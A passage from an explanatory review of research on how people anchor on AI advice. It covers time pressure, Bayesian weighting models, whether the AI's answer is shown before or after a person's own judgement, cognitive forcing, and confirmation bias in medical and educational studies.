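The results also seem to conflict with the four studies by Röseler and colleagues, in which time pressure did not increase anchoring. One possible reason is that people answering general-knowledge questions have little to gain from more time. Someone who knows almost nothing about how fast a house cat can run won't learn much by thinking for ten seconds instead of four. But a person checking an AI's answer often has a file to read, and can read more of it with more time.

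### Weighing an AI's prediction against other evidence

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, propose a model for decisions with two possible answers, such as whether a student will pass or fail a class. The person has the student's record, the AI's prediction and a prior belief about how common passes are. The model combines them as follows:

odds of a pass = (evidence from the record)^α × (evidence from the AI)^β × (prior odds)^γ

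The evidence from the record is the probability of such a record if the student passes, divided by its probability if the student fails. The evidence from the AI is the same ratio for its prediction. When all three exponents are 1, the formula is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, assuming that the record and the prediction are independent pieces of evidence.

Suppose the AI predicts a pass, and that it is right 70 per cent of the time both for students who pass and for students who fail. Its prediction then favours a pass by 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.33 to 1. Suppose also that the student's record favours a fail by 3 to 1, and that passes and fails are equally common. If β is 1, the odds of a pass are 2.33 / 3 ≈ 0.78, so the person should predict a fail. If β is 2, the odds are 2.33² / 3 ≈ 1.81, and she predicts a pass.

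Rastogi and colleagues define anchoring as a β above 1, which means that the person treats the AI's prediction as stronger evidence than it is. With a β of 2, she treats one prediction as if two equally accurate systems had made it independently. A β between 0 and 1 means that she gives it too little weight. (A γ above 1 means that she gives her prior belief too much weight, which is how the model represents confirmation bias.)

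However, overestimating the AI's accuracy can look the same as having a high β. A person who thinks the AI is right 85 per cent of the time will treat its prediction as favouring a pass by 0.85 / 0.15, or 5.67 to 1. If its true accuracy is 70 per cent, she will behave as if her β were about 2, even though she combines the evidence correctly.

The independence assumption is also doubtful when the AI bases its prediction on the same record the person reads. Its prediction then partly repeats evidence she has already counted, so a β of 1 may be too high.

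### An experiment with flipped predictions

Rastogi and colleagues used how often people agreed with the AI as a sign of anchoring, and did not estimate β. They tested whether people agreed less often when they had more time.

In the first experiment, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass a class. After 15 practice cases with feedback, each worker judged 36 students with the AI's prediction shown. Workers had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, in blocks of nine students, and could not move on early. In eight of the 36 cases, the researchers flipped a correct AI prediction. They chose cases of medium difficulty for this, so that a worker who studied the record had a reasonable chance of spotting the error.

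The researchers told the workers that the AI was 85 per cent accurate, and chose practice cases that matched this figure. In the test cases, only 58.3 per cent of the predictions shown were right.

Workers disagreed with the flipped predictions 48 per cent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67 per cent when they had 25. In the fitted trend, disagreement rose by about one percentage point for each extra second (95 per cent confidence interval 0.1 to 1.8). Disagreement with the other 28 predictions stayed close to 10 per cent at every time limit. Rastogi and colleagues concluded that more time reduces anchoring.

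Collins criticised this conclusion in 2025 because it rests on a single test that barely reaches statistical significance, with no preregistered analysis plan and no public data. He also suspects an error in the results chart, because 10 per cent disagreement is implausibly low.

His main objection is that the researchers misled the workers about the AI's accuracy, and that following deliberately misleading information isn't a bias. The model supports this objection. If passes and fails are equally common, a worker who believed the 85 per cent figure should have overruled the AI only when the record favoured the opposite answer by more than 5.67 to 1. At the AI's real accuracy of 58.3 per cent, the threshold would have been 1.4 to 1. A worker who reasoned perfectly from the false figure would therefore have appeared to have a β of about 5.

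The false figure was the same at every time limit, so it doesn't explain why disagreement rose when workers had more time. But Collins also points out that disagreement doesn't show that the workers were adjusting away from the AI's answer. They may instead have deferred to it unless they found a clear reason not to.

Suppose the AI wrongly predicts a pass. In 10 seconds, a worker reads enough of the record to favour a fail by 3 to 1, and in 25 seconds, enough to favour it by 8 to 1. If she believes the AI is 85 per cent accurate, she should accept its prediction after 10 seconds and reject it after 25. Her β is 1 both times, so she is not anchored. When the AI's prediction is right, more reading will usually confirm it, which would explain why the workers rarely disagreed with the other predictions however long they had.

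The extra time seems to have helped workers catch errors, whichever explanation is correct. To find out how much of the improvement came from reading more of the record, the researchers would have needed another group to judge the same students at each time limit without the AI.

### More time for doubtful predictions

An organisation can't give its staff more time for every case, so it makes sense to give them more time when the AI is most likely to be wrong. Rastogi and colleagues proved that the best policy based on the AI's confidence gives people as much time as possible when confidence is low and as little as possible when it is high. The proof assumes that extra time improves accuracy in low-confidence cases and reduces it in high-confidence ones, where people with more time may reject a correct answer.

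In a test of the policy, 479 workers each judged 40 students. The AI used seven facts about each student, and the workers saw those and three more. The AI's confidence was low in half of the cases. On its own, the AI was right 60 per cent of the time.

| Group | Seconds per case | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy when the AI was wrong and had low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
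| AI, constant time | 17.5 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, random time | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, more time when its confidence was low | 10 or 25 | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence on display | 10 or 25 | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Overall accuracy was roughly the same under every policy, and no policy did better than people working without the AI. The AI's wrong predictions influenced the workers. In the low-confidence cases where the AI was wrong, people who had the AI were right 37.5 per cent of the time, compared with 61.8 per cent for people who had the same 25 seconds but no AI.

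Extra time alone barely helped in these cases. Accuracy rose noticeably only when workers also saw whether the AI's confidence was high or low. No group saw the confidence label without the change in time limits, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

The label may have helped because it was informative. The AI was right in 70 per cent of the high-confidence cases, which implies that it was right in about 50 per cent of the low-confidence ones, no better than chance. A worker who learns that a prediction is doubtful should give it less weight, whether or not she was anchored before.

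Under the policy, workers had only 10 seconds for high-confidence cases. Those who did not see the label agreed with the AI on 84 per cent of these cases, compared with about 88 per cent in the constant-time and random-time groups. This was unexpected, because the first experiment suggested that less time would mean more agreement. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that these workers came to distrust the AI because they spent most of their time on its weakest predictions.

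### The cost of following the AI less

Collins noticed that whenever workers in the second experiment followed fewer of the AI's wrong predictions, they also followed fewer of its correct ones. A formula from Rastogi and colleagues shows how much this matters. When there are only two possible answers, a person is right if she agrees with a correct prediction or disagrees with a wrong one:

accuracy = P(agree if AI is right) × P(AI is right) + (1 − P(agree if AI is wrong)) × P(AI is wrong)

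(The paper's next version of the formula, which adds time, omits the "1 −", apparently by mistake. The version in its appendix is correct.)

Suppose the AI is right 70 per cent of the time, and a person agrees with 95 per cent of its correct predictions and 60 per cent of its wrong ones. Her accuracy is 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.40 × 0.3 = 0.785. A new procedure then makes her more sceptical, and she agrees with 85 per cent of the correct predictions and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. She now catches 60 per cent of the AI's errors instead of 40 per cent, but her accuracy falls slightly, to 0.85 × 0.7 + 0.60 × 0.3 = 0.775.

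The table shows the effect of the same change for AIs of different accuracy.

| AI's accuracy | Person's accuracy before | Person's accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| 70% | 78.5% | 77.5% |
| 85% | 86.8% | 81.3% |

Greater scepticism helps with the weakest AI but does harm with the strongest, where the person goes from slightly better than the AI to clearly worse. For scepticism to help, the fall in agreement with wrong predictions, divided by the fall in agreement with correct ones, must exceed the odds that the AI is right. Those odds are 1.5 for an AI that is right 60 per cent of the time and 5.67 for one that is right 85 per cent of the time.

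The second experiment seems to have involved this kind of trade-off. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, workers who saw its confidence were 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the constant-time group. These cases made up about a quarter of the total, so overall accuracy would have been almost 2 points higher if the two groups had been equally accurate on the rest. It was only 0.4 points higher, which suggests that the workers who saw the AI's confidence lost most of the gain by doing worse on other cases, although differences this small could be due to chance.

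Collins argues that people more often give AI too little weight than too much. He cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which found that people and AI working together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. That result doesn't show which mistake is more common, because people can fall short of the better partner by following a weak AI too much or a strong one too little. His own analysis of data from Dietvorst and colleagues gives more direct evidence, as people who could change ten of a statistical model's forecasts made them less accurate on average.

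### Time pressure in pathology

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, studied time pressure in a familiar professional task. Their 28 participants, almost all pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. At least two weeks later, they estimated the same percentages again, this time with an AI's estimate on display. In each round, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown.

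The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

Rosbach and colleagues measured automation bias using a threshold of 25 per cent tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. They counted cases in which an expert's unaided estimate was on the correct side of the threshold, but moved to the wrong side after the expert saw an AI estimate that was also on the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent. Some of these experts might have changed their minds on a second look without any AI, but no group repeated the task unaided, so we don't know how often that happens.

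Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, with 19 cases in 280 assessments in each condition. The bias did appear more severe under time pressure, as the experts' final estimates in these cases were wrong by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. But with only 19 cases in each condition, the difference is about 1.3 standard errors (treating the cases as independent), so it could easily be chance.

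The evidence that experts relied more on the AI under time pressure is better. Rosbach and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted each final estimate from the expert's own earlier estimate and the AI's:

| Condition | Coefficient on own estimate | Coefficient on AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No countdown | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Countdown | 0.50 | 0.48 |

When the AI's estimate is 20 points higher, the model predicts a final estimate 8.2 points higher without the countdown and 9.6 points higher with it. A separate measure of how far each expert moved towards the AI also rose from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.017).

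Rosbach and colleagues interpret the higher coefficient as stronger anchoring, but the experts also had good reason to rely more on the AI when they were hurried. Their unaided error was about 13 per cent larger with the countdown, while the AI's estimates were the same in both conditions. If 0.41 was the best weight on the AI without the countdown, and the experts' estimates were right on average with errors independent of the AI's, the increase in their error would raise the best weight to about 0.47. That is almost exactly the coefficient found with the countdown.

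This calculation doesn't show that 0.41 was the right weight to begin with. The experts also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own, although by less, so they could only partly tell its good estimates from its bad ones. Those with more experience relied on the AI less, which would protect them from its errors but could also lead them to ignore good advice.

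## Whether the AI's answer comes before or after one's own

An organisation that can't give its staff more time can still choose when they see the AI's answer. In AI-first order, a person sees the AI's output with the case, reads the evidence and then records a judgement. In human-first order, she reads the evidence, records a judgement, sees the AI's output, and then keeps or revises her judgement.

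The analyst who estimated a delay of seven weeks after seeing the AI's forecast of nine would have estimated four on her own. If she sees the forecast first, she never finds out that her own reading of the file pointed to four. The forecast may also narrow her thinking, because once she expects a long delay, she has less reason to consider a short one. If she writes down her own estimate first, the five-week gap between it and the AI's forecast gives her a reason to go back to the file and look for what she or the AI missed.

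But the four she wrote down can also anchor her. She may defend it because she has committed to it, or because she doesn't want to reopen a file she thought she had finished. Answering first therefore replaces one possible anchor with another, and which order is better depends on how good her answers and the AI's are.

### Early and late anchors

An anchor seems to have a stronger effect when people see it before the evidence. In the preprint *Bias by Necessity*, Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) asked 289 people to estimate eight quantities, such as the length of the Mississippi. Everyone read background information and saw a number that was clearly too high or too low. One group saw the number before the background information, and the other saw it after.

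Wu and colleagues divided the distance between each estimate and the anchor by the distance between the true value and the anchor. A result of 0 means the person stayed at the anchor, so lower values mean stronger anchoring, which is the reverse of the anchoring index. The average was 0.51 for people who saw the anchor first and 0.68 for those who saw it last. In a second experiment with 175 people, the difference between the two orders was larger when participants had to remember a six-digit number instead of a two-digit one.

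The reported size of the first effect is 0.52 standard deviations, but the averages and spreads in the same paragraph imply nearly 0.8. The experiments also involved no AI advice, and nobody recorded an estimate before seeing the anchor. They are better evidence about where to put an AI's answer on the page than about whether to make people answer first.

### Protection against misleading advice

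Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested both orders on 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. For each short classroom scenario, they chose one of four teaching plans and one of four rationales. An answer counted as correct only if both choices matched those of an expert panel. In one scenario, a pupil rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The experts considered silence alone weak evidence of disengagement, while the misleading AI recommendation treated the pupil as disengaged and emphasised calling on pupils at random.

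Yan randomly assigned 240 trainees to three groups of 80. The human-first group answered before seeing the AI's recommendation, the AI-first group saw the recommendation before answering, and the third group had no AI. The two AI groups judged 12 scenarios with recommendations that GPT-4 had drafted and Yan had edited. Six recommendations were correct, and six contained a deliberate error in equally professional language. The trainees did not know which recommendations were wrong and got no feedback. The AI-first group could also reread each scenario and revise their answer, so both groups answered twice.

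| Final answers | Human-first | AI-first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, after a correct recommendation | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Correct, after a misleading recommendation | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied a misleading recommendation in full | 25.8% | 46.8% |

When the recommendation was misleading, the human-first group was 16 percentage points more accurate than the AI-first group, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The human-first group was about as accurate as the group without AI, and the AI-first group was less accurate. When the recommendation was correct, both AI groups were more accurate than the group without AI, and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

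The trainees still changed some answers after writing them down. When the AI's recommendation was correct, the human-first group changed a wrong answer to a right one in 19.5 per cent of cases. Given their final accuracy, they must have corrected at least 36 per cent of their wrong first answers. When the recommendation was misleading, they changed a right answer to a wrong one in 10.3 per cent of cases.

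Yan did not preregister the analysis, and the same panel reviewed both the answer key and the recommendations. A more important limitation is that the AI was wrong half the time, far more often than most organisations would tolerate, so human-first order could protect people from many more errors than it usually would.

### Smaller differences with real systems

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the two orders using an AI that a pet healthcare company was considering using. Nineteen of the company's veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present in each. The AI gave its confidence in each finding and flagged those at 60 per cent or above. Eleven radiologists saw this output with the image, and eight saw it only after recording a provisional diagnosis. The correct answers came from a majority vote of 10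 to 13 other experts.

| Measure | AI-first | Human-first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, all findings | 91% | 89% |
| Share of the AI's flagged findings that radiologists also reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| Median time per image | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |
| Images for which radiologists found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The difference in overall agreement was statistically significant, though small. Fogliato and colleagues also looked at findings close to the 60 per cent threshold. A finding with an AI confidence of 61 per cent is barely more likely to be present than one at 59 per cent, but the AI flags only the first. At the threshold, the chance that a radiologist reported a finding jumped by 24 percentage points when the AI's answer came first and by 11 points when the radiologist's own answer came first.

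The flags probably don't explain most of the 11-point jump. The human-first radiologists made their diagnoses before seeing any flags, and afterwards added only 47 flagged findings, about 4 per cent of those they reviewed. Findings just above the threshold may have been easier to see. If so, the flags' own effect in the AI-first order was also well below 24 points.

The order made almost no difference for findings that needed immediate care. When the AI flagged these, radiologists who saw its answer first reported 67 per cent of them, and those who saw it after making their own assessment reported 65 per cent. For other flagged findings, the figures were 76 and 65 per cent. Perhaps the radiologists looked harder for life-threatening problems in the dogs, regardless of what the AI had flagged.

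Overall accuracy is a poor measure here, because only 7 per cent of the findings were present and a radiologist who reported nothing would have scored 93 per cent. It is more useful to compare accuracy on the findings where experts rarely disagree. On these, radiologists who saw the AI's answer first were more accurate when the AI was right (96 against 94 per cent) and less accurate when it was wrong (62 against 66 per cent). Both differences could be due to chance, but they are in the directions one would expect if seeing the AI's answer first makes people follow it more.

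Earlier experiments with lay participants also found little overall difference. Fogliato and colleagues report in their review that Green and Chen (2019) found marginal gains in predictive performance when people had to make their own prediction before seeing the AI's prediction. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) used a similar set-up and detected no anchoring and no difference in performance.

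These results are compatible with Yan's. If answering before seeing the AI's answer helps people when the AI is wrong and hurts them a little when it is right, the two effects can roughly cancel out with an AI that is usually right.

### The trial with clinicians

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 70 doctors in the United States. The doctors worked through up to six written cases, giving possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. Two graders marked each answer without knowing where it came from.

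The AI was a version of GPT-4 instructed to make its own assessment, compare it with the doctor's and criticise both. In the AI-first group, 27 doctors could use it from the start. In the human-first group, 43 doctors first answered using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases. They then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, read its response and revised or kept what they had written.

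| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Doctors in human-first order | 82% |
| Doctors in AI-first order | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% or 90% |

(Everett and colleagues give both figures for the AI alone.)

The 3-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant (95 per cent confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of answering first to 7.6 points in favour of seeing the AI's answer first). Doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that most affect a patient. But this was one of several secondary comparisons, and its confidence interval was 1.1 to 16 points, so the true advantage could be small.

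The rise from 75 to 82 per cent probably overstates how much the AI helped the human-first group. The 75 per cent is the average of that group's own first answers, and some of the doctors might have improved on a second look without any AI.

### The pull of the person's own answer

Human-first order can also bias the AI's answer. Everett and colleagues told the AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's view, but the text it received already contained the doctor's answers. They took 29 cases from each group and compared the AI's output with diagnoses that human-first doctors had given before using it. The output included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48 per cent of the human-first cases and in 3 per cent of the cases where the AI had answered without seeing a doctor's view. For the recommended next steps, the figures were 52 and 24 per cent.

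A doctor who finds her three diagnoses in the AI's list will probably feel more confident in them. But if the AI took them from her, its errors are correlated with hers, so its agreement is almost no evidence that the diagnoses are correct.

The trial therefore did not isolate the effect of human-first order. The human-first doctors may have scored slightly lower because they committed to their first answers, or because they got a less independent second opinion. In a better procedure, the AI would answer from the case alone, and the doctor would see its answer only after recording her own.

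Doctors may also stick to their own first answers. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) tested AMIE, a language model that Google had trained further on medical material. Twenty doctors worked on 302 difficult published cases, with two doctors assigned to each case. Each listed possible diagnoses without help. One then revised their own list using AMIE, and the other used search engines and standard references.

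Before the doctors had any help, about a third of their lists included the right diagnosis. The share rose to 44.4 per cent with search and 51.7 per cent with AMIE, but AMIE's own lists included it 59.1 per cent of the time, so the doctors would have done better by submitting those. McDuff and colleagues concluded from interviews that the doctors tended to anchor on their first lists, and that the two-stage design might have made this worse.

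The interviews are weak evidence about the cause. The study had no AI-first group, so it can't show whether the doctors would have used more of AMIE's suggestions if they had seen them first. The doctors also said they discarded suggestions they thought were wrong, so they may have rejected some correct diagnoses without being anchored.

The veterinary radiologists held to their first answers more firmly. The human-first group changed only 70 of 10,560 decisions after seeing the AI's output, about 5 per cent of those where they had disagreed with the AI. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they had reported something the AI had not flagged (6 per cent of such findings, against 11 per cent in the AI-first group). The AI was more accurate than they were, so they probably should have changed more. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people prefer to avoid the effort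 of reopening a finished diagnosis.

### Errors corrected and errors introduced

The case for having people answer first depends on how often seeing an AI's answer leads them to abandon a correct one. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) counted these cases in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*. Thirteen ear specialists and trainees each diagnosed 100 images of the ear, then diagnosed the same images three months later with an AI's predictions shown, which gave 1,300 pairs of diagnoses.

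With the AI, the clinicians corrected 384 of their earlier errors and got 46 diagnoses wrong that they had previously got right. Both totals include changes that the AI didn't cause. In 33 of the 46 new errors, the AI's answer matched the clinician's correct first answer, so the AI is very unlikely to have caused the change. Yi and colleagues think these clinicians read the image differently the second time. The AI may have caused the other 13 errors. By contrast, the published counts imply that in 379 of the 384 corrections the clinician had switched to the AI's answer.

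The AMIE study had similar results. Doctors who used AMIE added the right diagnosis to their lists in 73 cases and dropped it in 11, while doctors who used search added it in 37 and dropped it in 12. People evidently drop some correct answers whenever they revise their work, so a count of dropped answers means little without a comparison group.

The ear clinicians could partly tell good advice from bad. They corrected a wrong first answer about 85 per cent of the time when the AI was right, and gave up a right first answer about 30 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong. Both figures are calculated from the same counts, and the second is shaky because the AI was wrong on only five images.

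The most experienced clinicians gained the least. Three professors corrected 48 errors but changed 15 correct diagnoses to wrong ones, while ten residents corrected 336 errors and changed 31 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. The professors were right more often initially, so they had fewer errors to correct and more correct diagnoses to lose.

The clinicians were unlikely to remember what they had written three months before, so the second session was in effect AI-first and the study did not test order. Some of the improvement may reflect what they learned in between. Still, having them answer first could have added little, since preventing all 13 losses would have raised accuracy by one percentage point. That gain would have disappeared if committing to a first answer had also made them reject 13 of the 379 good corrections, or about 3 per cent.

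### The two-lists theorem

Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023) proved in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* that, under certain assumptions, a fully anchored person and an algorithm are less accurate together than the algorithm is alone. In their model, an algorithm ranks several options and shows the top few to a person, who must pick one of those. The choice counts as a success only if it is the best of all the options.

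Both the person and the algorithm make random errors in ranking. The more pairs of options a ranking has in the wrong order, the less likely it is:

probability of a ranking = exp(−φ × number of pairs in the wrong order) / Z

Here φ measures accuracy, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose there are three possible diagnoses whose true order is A, B, C, so A is the right answer. The algorithm shows its top two, and φ is 1 for both the algorithm and the doctor. The algorithm then ranks A first 66.5 per cent of the time, second 24.5 per cent and last 9.0 per cent.

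If the doctor ranks the diagnoses independently and picks whichever of the algorithm's two options she ranks higher, she chooses A 69.3 per cent of the time, which is better than she or the algorithm could do alone. This happens because the algorithm rarely leaves A off the list, and when it puts A second, the doctor often picks A anyway. Donahue and colleagues proved that such a gain always occurs when the doctor and the algorithm are independent and equally accurate and the algorithm shows exactly two options.

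A fully anchored doctor treats the algorithm's ranking as the truth, and her own ranking varies randomly around it. She picks the algorithm's first choice 73.1 per cent of the time and its second choice 26.9 per cent, whichever of them is right. Her chance of picking A is

0.665 × 0.731 + 0.245 × 0.269 ≈ 0.552

This is about 11 percentage points worse than the algorithm alone. According to the theorem, a fully anchored pair always does worse than the algorithm alone, however accurate the person and the algorithm are, as long as the person has a choice and the algorithm leaves out at least one option. The algorithm's first choice is more likely to be right than any of its lower-ranked choices. An anchored person has no information about when to depart from it, so her departures lose more correct answers than they gain.

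Donahue and colleagues represent partial anchoring with a weight w. The doctor's chance of producing a ranking then depends on (1 − w) times its distance from the true order plus w times its distance from the algorithm's order, where distance is the number of pairs in a different order. In the three-diagnosis example, the formula gives these results:

| Strength of anchoring (w) | Chance that the pair picks A |
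|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% |
| 0.25 | 66.1% |
| 0.5 | 62.4% |
| 1 | 55.2% |

Even a weight of 0.25 removes the benefit of working together, since the algorithm alone picks A 66.5 per cent of the time.

The model defines full anchoring in an odd way, though. The doctor in its theorem has lost her own information but still departs from the algorithm at random, so she does worse than a doctor who copied the algorithm's first choice and matched its 66.5 per cent. Real people usually keep some information of their own, as the ear clinicians did when they rejected most of the AI's wrong answers.

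In this model, anchoring would be prevented if the doctor settled her ranking before she saw the algorithm's list. That wouldn't help if the same misleading test result led both her and the algorithm to the same errors. Donahue and colleagues also suggest that anchoring is a danger when the algorithm presents its options in order, so showing them unranked might reduce it.

Independence isn't enough to make the pair better than the algorithm alone if the algorithm is clearly better than the person. In the three-option case, a noticeably less accurate algorithm can still improve a person's results, but a less accurate person improves an algorithm's results only if the two are almost equally accurate. This fits the results for the radiologists, the doctors in both studies and the ear clinicians. In each case, the AI alone scored higher on the main measure than the people who used it, though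 the difference wasn't always statistically significant.

### Cognitive forcing

Having people answer before they see the AI's answer is one form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think before they accept an answer. The idea came from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs serve the same purpose. A designer can also make people wait while the AI's answer appears to load, or show the answer only to those who ask for it.

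*To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, found that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance on an AI more than explanations of its recommendations did. However, people tended to trust and like the designs less when they performed better with them. People with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy thinking hard, also benefited more than others. Cognitive forcing may therefore give more help to staff who were already inclined to check the AI's work than to their colleagues.

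*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the same trade-off in its review of earlier work: people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. The radiologists' answers are consistent with this. On a scale from 1 to 7, the human-first group rated the AI's effect on their speed at 2.5 on average, and the AI-first group rated it at 4.2. The human-first group also seemed less willing to use the tool in their daily work, although that difference could be due to chance. People may soon stop following a procedure they dislike once the experiment is over.

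Studies differ on how much longer people take when they answer before seeing the AI's answer. Fogliato and colleagues report that in earlier studies cognitive forcing improved decisions but made them slower. In their own study, human-first radiologists took no longer than the others, though individual speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a moderate difference. In Everett and colleagues' trial with clinicians, cases took 688 seconds in the human-first order and 631 in the AI-first order, which was not a significant difference. After they excluded six human-first doctors who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds, or about 15 per cent, and became significant.

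### When human-first order is worth it

People follow the AI less when they answer before seeing its answer. So, as with scepticism, answering first helps overall only if the gain when the AI is wrong, divided by the loss when it is right, exceeds the odds that it is right.

In Yan's experiment, the gain was 16.2 percentage points and the loss was 1.0, so human-first order would be more accurate with any AI that is right less than about 94 per cent of the time. But that threshold depends heavily on the loss, which the experiment didn't measure precisely. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the loss was nearer 4 or 5 points, which lowers the threshold to about 78 per cent. At the unfavourable end of the confidence interval, the loss would be about 12 points and the threshold about 57 per cent.

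For the radiologists' clearest findings, the gain was 4 points and the loss was 2, so human-first order would help overall only if the AI were right less than two-thirds of the time. The radiologists' AI was right 94 per cent of the time across all findings. These estimates are even less certain than Yan's, but they suggest that human-first order can improve little when the AI is reliable.

Human-first order therefore makes most sense when the AI is often wrong or has no track record, and when the person has information that the AI lacks. It also makes sense when following a wrong answer would do much more harm than rejecting a right one. The rule doesn't account for this difference because it counts all errors equally. Human-first order makes least sense for quick, routine cases in which the AI is much more accurate than the person.

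Human-first order also leaves a record of what people thought before they saw the AI's answer. The analyst's firm would need such a record to work out how much weight its staff give the AI and how much they should give it. It could ask for first judgements on a random tenth of files and use AI-first order for the rest, which would provide most of the information with about a tenth of the extra time.

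## How a first AI answer steers the search for evidence

Many AI systems give an answer in words, such as a diagnosis. A diagnosis of "pneumonia" can anchor a doctor even though she can't adjust it by a few points, as she could a number. It gives her a hypothesis to check, and people tend to check a hypothesis by looking for evidence that fits it.

Psychologists call this confirmation bias. *What's the Difference?* (2026), drawing on a review by Nickerson, divides it into biased search for information, biased interpretation of ambiguous evidence and biased memory.

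Suppose a breathless patient has either pneumonia or heart failure, with equal probability, and an AI that is right 70 per cent of the time diagnoses pneumonia. The odds of pneumonia are then 2.33 to 1. The doctor looks for shadows on the lungs and finds them. If shadows appear in 90 per cent of pneumonia cases and 75 per cent of heart failure cases (made-up figures), the odds rise only to 2.33 × 0.9 / 0.75 = 2.8. Next she could check whether the heart is enlarged. If 20 per cent of pneumonia patients and 70 per cent of heart failure patients have an enlarged heart, and this patient has one, the odds fall to 2.8 × 0.2 / 0.7 = 0.8, and heart failure becomes the more likely diagnosis.

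A doctor who stops after finding the shadows weighs what she saw correctly but gets the diagnosis wrong because she didn't look at the heart. Another doctor might see the enlarged heart and attribute it to the angle of the X-ray, which is biased interpretation. A third might treat the shadows as strong evidence of pneumonia because they are typical of it, and forget that they are nearly as typical of heart failure.

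This resembles the selective accessibility theory of anchoring, but that theory is about which facts people recall. Here the evidence is on the screen, so the failed replications of the theory's findings don't settle whether people search that evidence selectively.

People can miss conspicuous things while looking for something else. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched scans for lung nodules. Researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and about 83 per cent of the radiologists missed it. Still, if an AI is usually right and time is short, it makes sense to look first where its answer points.

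### Wrong advice on chest X-rays

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, tested how doctors respond to wrong diagnostic advice. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who also read chest X-rays but with less training. Each doctor saw eight X-rays with a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis, rated the quality of the advice and gave a final diagnosis. The advice was accurate in six cases and inaccurate in two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

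| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in accuracy when the advice was inaccurate (percentage points) | 40.1 | 37.5 |
| Wrong in both cases with inaccurate advice | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Right in both cases with inaccurate advice | 28.3% | 17.3% |

These figures imply that radiologists were right about 90 per cent of the time after accurate advice and 50 per cent after inaccurate advice, and that the other doctors were right about 75 and 38 per cent of the time.

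The label made no significant difference to accuracy in either group. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but they were no better at rejecting it. The danger in this experiment therefore came from seeing an answer first, regardless of its supposed source. The source may matter more in real breast screening. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that second readers were more likely to overturn a wrong first reading when it came from an AI than when it came from a person, with about twice the odds of a correct final decision.

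The 40-point fall doesn't show how much harm the inaccurate advice did, because no group worked without advice. If radiologists would have been right 80 per cent of the time on their own, accurate advice raised their accuracy by 10 points and inaccurate advice lowered it by 30. If they would have been right 60 per cent of the time, those figures would be 30 and 10.

Gaube and colleagues suggest that the advice anchored doctors to a diagnosis and led them to look for features consistent with it. The large gap between accurate and inaccurate advice in two cases supports this. In those cases, the abnormality was in a place doctors often overlook, behind the heart or at the top of the lungs. A doctor who already has a plausible diagnosis has little reason to check there. But the researchers didn't record where doctors looked, and doctors might also follow advice more on these cases because they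 are hard.

Experience seems to reduce the influence of a wrong answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists sorted mammograms into BI-RADS categories, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI suggested a category for each. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, which had only nine readers, false AI marks cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable from 63 to 23 per cent, while the most experienced readers stayed at 63 per cent. Some of the difference between inexperienced and experienced readers is reasonable, since a less accurate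 reader should give an AI's answer more weight.

### What intensive care doctors looked at

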